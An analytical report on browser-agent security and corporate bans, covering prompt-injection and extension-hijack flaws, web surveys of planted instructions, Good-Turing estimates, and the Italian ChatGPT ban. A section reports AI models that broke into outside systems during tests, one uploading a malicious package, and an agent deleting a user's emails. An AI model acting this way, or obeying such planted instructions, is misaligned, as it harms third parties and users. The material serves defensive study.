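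Attackers can exploit some flaws without the agent reading a hostile page. In May, LayerX found that any browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could send instructions to Claude's extension for Chrome (summarised in IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026)).

In July, Manifold Security found another way to do nearly the same thing. Claude's extension offers nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this would happen silently.

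In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could also manipulate agents from companies other than Anthropic, namely those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

To use such a flaw, an attacker first has to get an extension onto the victim's computer, which criminals already do. Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) describes 16 extensions, apparently from a single operator, that stole users' ChatGPT sessions. The stolen sessions gave the operator access to past chats and to any connected Google Drive, Slack or GitHub account. Fifteen of the extensions were in Chrome's official store. They did not take over a browser agent, but the same operator could presumably have tried that too.

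### How new the flaws were

The table lists the main flaws in order of publication. Gartner's advice came between the second and the third.

| Published | Flaw | Boundary that failed | New or known kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Hidden comment read by Comet (Chaikin and Sahib) | Page text and the user's request | Known from other AI software |
| November 2025 | HashJack (Simonovich) | Web address and the user's request | Known, with a new hiding place |
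| January 2026 | Attacks on unnamed browsers (Trail of Bits) | One website and another | Known, similar to decades-old web attacks |
| June 2026 | BioShocking (Mascellino) | The model's safety rules | Known from chatbots, new as a way to steal logins |
| July 2026 | Fake clicks in Claude for Chrome (Constantin) | One extension and another | Known from chatbots since 2025 |
| August 2026 | Purchase through Rufus (Gulf News) | One company's agent and another's | Arguably new |
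| September 2026 | BragJack (Ofonagoro) | Extensions and the browser's agent | Known from chatbots since 2025, now in five products |

The purchase through Rufus is the best candidate for a surprise, because none of the earlier flaws in the table involved one company's agent asking another company's agent to do something the first agent's safeguard forbade. The extension attacks were less surprising, because LayerX had already shown in July 2025 that any browser extension could insert prompts into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The 2026 research extended this to agents that act in the user's accounts. Xu was right that more flaws would emerge, but most were new ways to exploit a weakness that was already public, namely that agents follow instructions from strangers while holding the user's credentials.

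Some of these flaws may not have existed in December 2025. Google released auto browse the following month, and the other products changed all year. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January, so at least those flaws probably existed when Gartner wrote. Vendors add hidden flaws with every new feature, although Xu's phrase suggests a fixed number that researchers gradually find.

In December 2025, a company could have allowed browser agents but kept them out of every signed-in account. That one precaution, based on what was already public, would have prevented most of the worst outcomes, including some from flaws that nobody had reported yet. BioShocking would have had no repository to copy from, the fake clicks would not have opened an inbox, and Atlas could not have written to anyone's contacts or filled an Amazon cart. The rule would have done less against HashJack, because an assistant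 can display a false phone number without any account, and it would not have kept Comet away from files on the computer.

### Estimating how many kinds remain

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know the chance that the next butterfly they catch will be of a species they haven't caught before. The mathematician Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed an estimate for such problems while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate depends on how many kinds have turned up exactly once.

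chance that the next is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ total number seen

Suppose that a researcher has collected 30 reports of flaws in browser agents, and that 6 of them are the only one of their kind. These numbers are invented. The Good-Turing estimate is

6 ÷ 30 = **20%**

Comparing each of the 30 reports with the other 29 shows why this estimate works. A report that is the only one of its kind would have looked new to someone who had read only the others. Six of the 30 reports are like this, so a further report from the same source should look new about 20% of the time. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist, which makes it attractive for unknown risks.

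If the chance stayed at 20%, the probability of at least one new kind in the next ten reports would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The estimate is rough because it rests on a count of only six. That count could easily have been three or ten by luck, which would make the chance 10% or 33%. The estimate also doesn't measure how much damage a new kind would do.

The main difficulty is that Good-Turing assumes reports are drawn at random from all existing flaws, but security researchers don't choose flaws at random. They rarely publish a flaw that others have already described, so repeats are missing from the record and the estimate comes out too high. They also follow one another, which produces runs of similar reports and makes the estimate too low. LayerX's discovery in May, for example, gave anyone looking for a publishable flaw a reason to test extensions. Vendors also keep some reports private.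 Criminals, whose choices matter most to a company, may look for quite different flaws from those researchers present at conferences.

The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of flaw. Trail of Bits sorts attacks by the path that data takes: from outside into the agent's chat, from the user's accounts into the chat, from the chat back into those accounts, and from the chat out to the internet. An entirely new kind would be rare under categories this broad, while the narrowest categories would make every trick in the table a kind of its own.

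If the seven flaws in the table are sorted by whether the attack relied on planted instructions, a fictional game, an extension or a second agent, two kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. If all seven count as one kind, because in each case an outsider gets around a limit on the agent, the estimate is 0%. If each counts as its own kind, it is 100%. Seven notable flaws are also not a random sample. A company would do better to sort flaws by the precaution that stops them, because a "new kind" would then be one that its existing precautions don't cover.

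### Planted instructions on the live web

Researchers' demonstrations show what attackers could do. To learn what they are actually doing, several teams have searched the public web for planted instructions.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those that tell an AI to ignore its instructions. Most of the pages they found were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. They then used Gemini to assess whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

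Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as a request to change the AI's tone. Some site owners added helpful guidance for AI summaries, some tried to make AI assistants recommend their business, and some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to text that never stopped loading. Google classed only attempts to steal or destroy data as malicious. These came mostly from individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

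The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also covers only three months, and a few very active website owners might account for much of it. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to automate their work.

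In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

More than half of the instructions were meant to make the AI produce rubbish. Thousands more told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, or were tests of whether a visitor was an AI. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 80% of the instructions on their own sites. Only 13 instructions, on ten pages, were meant to obtain secret information, and nine of those only told the AI to reveal its developer's instructions to it. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as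 one to delete a database.

These figures allow a better guess than the invented rates in the earlier example, where a company's agents read 1.2 million pages a year. At one page in 124,000, the agents would come across about ten pages a year with planted instructions, most of them harmless. At ten pages in 1.2 billion, they would come across one that tried to steal information roughly once every hundred years.

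The second figure offers little reassurance, because the survey didn't cover the places where theft is most likely. Common Crawl excludes email, private messages, pages behind a login and most social media. A careful attacker can also show the hostile text only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and write that "the magnitude of any unseen classes remains an open question". The low rate is still useful for judging a task like comparing hotel prices on well-known public sites, where an agent probably meets few planted instructions. Travel sites had comparatively low rates in this survey.

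The survey also provides real counts for the Good-Turing estimate. The 15,387 instructions followed only 363 patterns of wording, and 144 of those patterns appeared only once.

144 ÷ 15,387 = **0.9%**

This suggests that the next planted instruction would almost certainly repeat a known pattern. But one website can copy the same sentence onto hundreds of pages, so the copies are not independent. If each of the 2,042 websites counts as one observation, the estimated chance of a new pattern rises to at least 7%, because patterns repeated on only one site then also count as seen once. Neither figure covers attacks that avoid all the known phrases, since the search would have missed them.

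Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats. Small models followed the planted instruction in up to 8% of cases when they received plain text. Larger models followed it much less often, as did models given formats that preserved the structure of the page. Commercial models such as GPT followed it 0.6% of the time overall. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it. The test involved only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would act on such instructions.

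Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more serious intentions behind pages that its own security products had encountered. The 12 cases it described in March 2026 included pages with instructions for an AI agent to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another page, for a product that Unit 42 considers a scam, contained 24 attempts to get an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it could rarely see whether an attack had worked. It knew of no confirmed case of the attack on advertisement reviews succeeding against a real system.

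Others have found signs of organised crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search results to make agents more likely to find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten more hostile instructions, whose aims included fraud and stealing access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that several websites shared the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated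 campaign.

Attackers also plant instructions in add-ons for agents. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security examined 542,207 pieces of open-source software, including MCP servers (which give AI agents extra tools) and skills (packages of instructions for agents). According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or similar manipulation. These percentages apply only to the flagged items, but they suggest that scans of web pages miss a growing part of the problem.

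### Confirmed losses

Confirmed victims are much harder to find. Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Unit 42 all found instructions aimed at agents, but none of them identified a person or company that lost money or data because a browser agent obeyed. The campaigns Zscaler reported show that criminals consider such attacks worth some effort, but not how often the attacks make money.

Counting entries in AI incident databases can overstate real losses, because an entry may report a researcher's demonstration as actual harm. *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes the harm from BioShocking as "direct and realized", although LayerX had used a harmless file in its test. AI generates the text of these entries, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views.

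A defender of browser agents could argue that if they were as dangerous as Gartner suggested, victims would have appeared by now. How good this argument is depends on how likely a loss would be to become public. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that agents are causing serious losses and that they are not. Suppose also that if they are, there is a 20% chance that a clear case becomes public within a year, and that if they aren't, there is a 2% chance of a false alarm. These figures are invented. After a year without a public case, the probability that agents are causing serious losses is

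(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = **45%**

A year without public reports of serious losses has lowered the probability of such losses only from 50% to 45%. If they had a 90% chance of becoming public, the probability would have fallen to 9%.

For browser agents, the chance of a loss becoming public is probably closer to the low figure. A bank treats the agent's clicks as the customer's own, so its records show an ordinary payment. The customer may blame a mistaken click or a stolen password. A company that traces the loss to an agent has little reason to announce it, and may file it under phishing if it has no category for hijacked agents. Copied data is harder to notice than missing money because the owner still has the original.

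Low use of these products may also explain part of the lack of recorded incidents. Google points out that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unreliable. If so, agents were fairly safe in 2026 partly for reasons that would disappear as more people used them for more valuable tasks.

### Break-ins during security tests

The best-documented break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests, not criminal attacks. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software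 repository, where developers download code.

Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers wanted, but found no attempt to hide anything. UK government testers reported a separate case.

Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported on Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported on Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

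These models were taking part in hacking exercises, so the incidents don't show how likely a browser agent is to attack a website. They are a good test of whether people had listed the right risks, because they involved neither a planted instruction nor a careless user. Gartner's named risks did not include an agent that breaks into another company on its own initiative. Unit 42 classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, so it has no category for a case without an attacker.

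Researchers who study AI systems had already seen something similar, however. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer another way. The model never left OpenAI's test network, but this case also combined a hacking task, a mistake in the test set-up, and a model that used whatever it could reach. The risk was unknown to companies choosing a browser, but OpenAI had described it in print more than a year before Gartner wrote.

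The incidents also resemble two of the attacks on browser agents. LayerX's puzzle presented the theft of login credentials as part of a game, and Zenity used hidden instructions to tell Atlas that the people on WhatsApp were fake. In Anthropic's tests, the developers themselves supplied the false story. In all three cases, models did real harm, or would have done, after somebody told them that the situation wasn't real. A company could test whether its agent becomes more reckless when a page is labelled as a demonstration.

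Blocking browser agents would not have helped the companies whose systems these models entered, because those companies weren't using the models and someone else decided to run the tests.

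## What happens when a tool is blocked

Blocking a tool makes a company safer only if people stop using it, and those who stop lose whatever the tool did for them. The best evidence on both points comes from Italy, where ChatGPT users lost access overnight in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT was little more than a chatbot then and couldn't act in anyone's accounts, so the episode is evidence of how people react to a block, but not of how dangerous agents are.

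### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority decided that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. Pollicino and De Gregorio's *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* questions whether the ban was effective and proportionate, but the authority did set conditions for lifting it and gave OpenAI until the end of April to meet them. OpenAI made changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

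Comparing companies that ban a tool with companies that allow it can be misleading, because cautious companies differ from others in many ways. In Italy, everyone lost ChatGPT at the same time, whatever their employer thought of it. Economists could therefore use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in similar countries

If programmers' output fell by 8% in Italy and by 3% in France as Easter approached, the method would attribute the remaining 5 percentage points to the ban. It assumes that, without the ban, output in Italy would have fallen as much as it did in France.

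*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) applied this method to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared about 1,800 Italian users with about 6,400 in Austria and France, and reported that the Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered.

That figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it measures only whether a user released a finished version of a program on a given day. Users did so on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. For roughly 960 Italians over two days, that is about 23 fewer releases. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

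A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. The 50% fall no longer appears in the results. The ban had no significant overall effect on whether Italians produced anything on a given day, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. Italians did close fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and requests for changes. Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have slowed beginners down, though ChatGPT could also have distracted them.

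*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and that Italians took up fewer new programming languages. Beginners' productivity fell most in this study, the opposite of the earlier result.

The studies seem to disagree because Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user had made any that day. A programmer who made two contributions instead of five would look less productive in the first study and unchanged in the second. The length of the studies doesn't explain the disagreement, since Bonabi and colleagues found an even larger fall of 8.7% in the first week alone. Counts are the better measure of lost output, so the ban probably reduced Italian programmers' output by several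 per cent. A ban today would probably reduce it more, because AI tools now do much more of the work.

Another estimate comes from the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. That gap seems too large to result from losing a chatbot for four weeks, unless investors feared a much longer ban or something else was hurting the same companies.

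### How Italians got around the ban

The easiest way around the ban was a virtual private network, or VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale on the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that about 9% more Italians than expected used Tor bridges, which are unlisted entrances to a network that hides a user's location. Few people use these bridges, and these figures don't show how many Italians got back into ChatGPT.

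Those who did made the ban look less costly than it was, because researchers still counted them among the people without access. If a share *c* of users got around the ban completely, then

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect

This gives a crude way to estimate how many people got around the ban. Suppose nobody did in the first week, when productivity was down 8.7%, and that people who never regained access kept losing the same amount. An average fall of 6.4% over the whole ban would then imply that *c* was 1 − 6.4/8.7, or about 26%. Some of those people may have switched to another AI tool instead of using a VPN. The gap between the two productivity figures could also be due to chance, and Bonabi and colleagues treat them as similar.

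More direct evidence comes from financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The software makes mistakes, but they could explain the measured drop in AI use only if they had changed in Italy during the weeks of the ban. The ban therefore reduced AI use even though any analyst could have found instructions online for getting around it.

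An employer can enforce a block more strictly than Italy did. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people probably used them mostly at home. But employees can still use a tool their employer blocks everywhere else, whereas OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy.

These studies measured the harm the ban caused and how people evaded it, but not whether Italians' personal data was any safer during those four weeks, which was the purpose of the ban.

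### The OpenClaw restrictions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, carries out commands and connects to services such as email. It spread quickly in January 2026 under its earlier names, Clawdbot and MoltBot. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report that Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, sent his 20 employees a late-night warning to keep the agent off company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts". An executive at Meta told staff to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

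In early February the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that government agencies and state-owned companies in China warned employees not to install it on office devices.

Grad's warning described the software as "unvetted" and, like Gartner's advice, did not point to a particular flaw. Reports of specific flaws soon followed. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists a way to get past OpenClaw's login check and a way to plant malicious text in its logs. The security company Adversa AI counted more than 800 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace within two months and also reported a critical flaw that let attackers run their own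 code. OpenClaw also began deleting large numbers of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, with no attacker involved.

Companies that blocked OpenClaw before they knew of these problems turned out to be right. That is some support for blocking new agents early, but people remember OpenClaw partly because so much went wrong. A fair test would also count new tools that companies blocked for the same reason but that proved harmless.

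Grad's ban was also only partial. Employees could still try OpenClaw on their own computers if they kept it away from work accounts. People have less reason to break a rule secretly when it still lets them try the tool they are curious about.

Interest in the agent continued after the restrictions. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, and Nvidia and several start-ups began working on safer versions for companies. The bans may have encouraged this work by showing that large customers would refuse the original, though its flaws alone might have been enough to prompt it.

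Adversa AI compares the episode with the early bans on ChatGPT. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Adversa AI argues that employees kept trying to use ChatGPT despite such bans, and that most organisations later adopted much the same technology in Microsoft's Copilot. Adversa AI sells security for AI systems, so it benefits when companies adopt them. The bans may still have worked, since a company may have avoided a leak by waiting for a version with business terms and data controls. There seem to be no public figures on how many employees obeyed either set of bans.

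### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

An older pause, in genetic research, is better documented. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Nobody knew how likely this was, and Berg postponed the experiment.

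In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. Berg and his colleagues asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early the next year.

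About 140 people attended that meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with containment that matched each experiment's estimated risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous experiments. The NIH turned this into detailed rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks, and also required riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

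To test the danger directly, NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment, and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, and it helped that the pause was narrow and short. Most biologists could continue their work, and those who had to stop knew that a meeting would take up the question within months. Waiting also had option value because somebody was responsible for finding out more. The weakened bacteria reduced the harm an accident could do, as a separate account with a spending limit does for a browser agent.

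Compliance was also easier to achieve than it would be in an office. Only a few laboratories could do the work, they depended on grants, and they had to publish their methods to get credit for a discovery. An employee who secretly uses an agent to fill in expense forms doesn't have to publish how they did it. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

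The good outcome shows that a pause can lead to graded rules when its organisers plan for them from the start. The pause may not have prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people feared.

### Use where no rule exists

Unsanctioned use, often called shadow AI, is employees' use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. The figures are high, but many of these employees have broken no rule, because their employer never made one. The figures therefore don't prove that bans fail, though critics of Gartner often treat them as proof.

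The most trustworthy figures come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), by two economists who don't sell security software. They surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark at the end of 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Some of the unsupportive employers may have forbidden chatbots, but most of the use there seems to have happened without any rule in place.

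There is much less evidence for AI browsers. Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks where company data goes, recorded downloads of Atlas on its customers' computers in the browser's first week, about six weeks before Gartner's advice. Cyberhaven's *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025) reports that 27.7% of companies had at least one employee who had downloaded Atlas. Only 1.7% of corporate Macs had it, so most of those companies had very few users. Cyberhaven also writes that 67% of "users" in the technology sector had downloaded it, which can't be consistent with the 1.7% figure unless it means 67% of companies.

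A download is also a poor measure of use. Daily downloads fell from 7 per 1,000 Macs on the first day to 1.3 per 1,000 a week later, which looks like a burst of curiosity. Cyberhaven did not report whether any of the employers had forbidden Atlas. The browser was available by default on OpenAI's Business plan and off by default on its Enterprise plan, according to the company's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*. But anyone could install the consumer version and sign in with a personal account.

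Other figures mix different kinds of behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. That could include an employee who typed a customer's name into an approved chatbot. Akamai reports data from LayerX, a company it bought, showing that 47% of workplace conversations with AI go through personal accounts. One heavy user can account for hundreds of those conversations, and some employers allow personal accounts.

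Complete bans on AI are uncommon. The research firm Omdia surveyed 400 IT and security professionals in North America for Google, which sells a managed version of Chrome to companies. Cunningham (2026), in *Securing AI in the browser is a top priority for IT Leaders*, reports that 92% of their organisations let employees use public generative AI applications. So most employees who use an unapproved tool probably work somewhere that allows at least one other. If their tool is blocked, they may be more likely to switch to an approved one than to give up AI.

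### Use despite a rule

Neon Cyber, which sells browser security, asked more directly about rule-breaking when it surveyed 227 American knowledge workers in May 2026 for *Quantifying Shadow AI Risk in the Browser*. The survey found that 63.0% had a clear AI policy that they understood, and that 48.3% of those people knowingly used unapproved tools anyway. Neon Cyber concludes that policies have not reduced the risk and that companies need enforcement in the browser.

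Its own numbers suggest otherwise. Across the whole sample, 124 people (54.6%) used unapproved tools. Of the roughly 143 respondents with a clear policy, 69 did (about 48%), so the other 55 must come from the roughly 84 respondents without one (about 65%).

| | Respondents | Used unapproved tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear policy | 143 | 69 | 48% |
| No clear policy | 84 | 55 | 65% |

People with a clear policy were 17 percentage points less likely to use unapproved tools. With so few respondents, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. It could also be smaller if some people with a policy used unapproved tools without knowing it and were counted as non-users. This is hard to check because Neon Cyber doesn't publish the wording of its questions. The policies also may not have caused the difference, since careful companies may hire careful people.

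A more serious problem is that the survey included only people who use AI at work. If a ban persuades half of a company's employees to stop using AI, the survey leaves them out and covers only the people the ban didn't stop. Surveys like this will make any ban look less effective than it is.

Interviews can explain why people break a ban, but not how many do. *“Game Changer” or “Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance”?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it secretly. One interviewee described the choice as whether to "use it behind the scenes" and keep their job. An AI assistant can save a screen reader user a long series of key presses during a meeting, so a ban burdens these employees much more than it does most of their colleagues. One participant with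 some supervisory duties had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use when the work seemed responsible and good.

### What counts as an AI browser

A company that wants to block AI browsers has to decide which products count. Gartner's definition includes Edge and Chrome, and an extension now offers the abilities of the Atlas browser. Security Boulevard adds that AI agents already work inside Slack, Zoom and Microsoft's office programs, and concludes that companies can't ban Microsoft the way they can ban the Comet browser.

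Agents are also moving out of the browser. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found that the number of people using the desktop applications of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot grew by 43% between January and June 2026. All of the growth came from Claude's, while use of the other two fell. According to the report, these applications can read local files and carry out actions. A rule written only for browsers wouldn't cover them.

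Canale and Soulis define an agent as a program that uses a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a repeated loop, and has tools that affect its surroundings. This definition covers both a commercial product and a script of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote, and it still applies when a product changes its name. But it is difficult to enforce because nothing on a computer marks a program as an agent, so in practice administrators have to block something more specific.

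| What the company blocks | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Named browsers, such as Comet | Installing them on company computers | New products and extensions |
| Extensions that aren't on an approved list | ChatGPT's extension for Chrome | Agents built into Chrome or Edge |
| The agent settings in Chrome and Edge | The built-in agents | Desktop applications and scripts |
| Connections to known AI services | Many agents on the company's network | Relays with harmless names, models that run on the laptop, and phones |

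A company can use all four kinds of blocking, so the table doesn't show that blocking is hopeless. But each added layer also stops more harmless uses, and somebody has to keep every list up to date.

Canale and Soulis tested how well a company could find the agents that get through. They built a detector for Windows and tried it on 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs. An agent typically connects to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many programming tools. They reasoned that each agent could have a "behavioural twin", an otherwise identical program that talks to a service without AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs.

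It did worse with agents that ran only now and then, and saw one in about a third of its scans. The detector scans once an hour. If the scans were independent, the chance of catching such an agent during an eight-hour day would be

1 − (2/3)⁸ = **96%**

The detector would therefore find regular use quickly, but it would probably miss someone who used an agent for five minutes. Browser agents are also harder to find than the agents in this test, because one of the detector's main clues is a program starting a command line, which an agent that only clicks and types in a browser may never do. Agents that work in a remote browser leave no trace on the laptop.

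### Do bans drive use out of sight?

Critics of Gartner argue that a ban moves risky behaviour to places where the company can't see it. Security Boulevard points out that an employee who can't use an AI sidebar can paste the same document into a chatbot in another tab. Randolph Barr, the head of security at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people try new tools at home first and then bring the habit to work. They may open work accounts on a personal laptop, or use a browser that syncs between home and office.

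On this view, an approved agent with supervision is safer than a ban, because the company at least knows who is using it. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of employees who bring their own AI to work, in which a ban left the risk close to what it was with only baseline measures. That result depends on the modelers' assumptions about how many people would disobey, which is the point in dispute. They also cite an IBM study of data breaches, in which companies with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, but those companies may have had weaker security in general.

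Many of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Security Boulevard's article ends by recommending security companies by name, and Cyberhaven, Neon Cyber, Akamai and Google all sell products for controlling how employees use AI. That interest doesn't make them wrong, but it may explain why their surveys more often count the people who evade rules than the people who obey them.

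A block can be useful even if some people ignore it. Italians could get around the ChatGPT ban with a VPN, but Italian analysts still used less AI. Employers can also prevent most people from installing anything on office computers. An agent on an employee's phone can't reach the payroll system unless the phone has access to it.

A hijacked agent in a signed-in account could read everything there and send messages in the employee's name. The comparison with pasting is also misleading, because an employee who pastes a document into a chatbot reveals only that document.

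Both sides could be right about human behaviour and still disagree about bans, because the outcome depends on how many people continue and how much more dangerous they become. A simple calculation separates the two:

total risk = number of users × risk per user

Suppose that a company has 100 employees and no rule, and that 40 of them use a browser agent, the same share as used chatbots without support in Denmark. If each user adds a risk of 1, the total risk is 40. The company then blocks agents, but 10 people continue in secret, and each is now twice as risky because nobody can warn them or notice that something has gone wrong. The total falls to 20. The number who continue and the doubling of risk are both invented. If a quarter of users continued, hidden use would have to be more than four times as risky as open use for the block to increase the total risk.

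Critics prefer an approved agent, which makes each user safer but also attracts more users. If 93 of the 100 employees adopted it, as they did with chatbots at the most supportive Danish employers, and nobody used anything else, the total risk would be lower than the block's 20 only if each user carried less than about 0.22 of the risk of someone using an unsupervised agent. Keeping the approved agent out of sensitive accounts may achieve that. A company might also accept a higher total risk in exchange for the work that 93 people get done with an agent.

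### Measuring hidden use

Nobody seems to have measured how many people keep using a browser agent after an employer blocks it, or what those people do with it. A large company could find out by blocking agents in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing agent use in those offices with the rest after six months.

Software on the company's computers would show how much use of the tool fell there. The company could see whether that use had moved elsewhere by checking how often people signed in to work accounts from personal devices. If these sign-ins rose much more in the blocked offices than in the others, the critics would have good evidence. If they barely changed, most people probably stopped using the tool.

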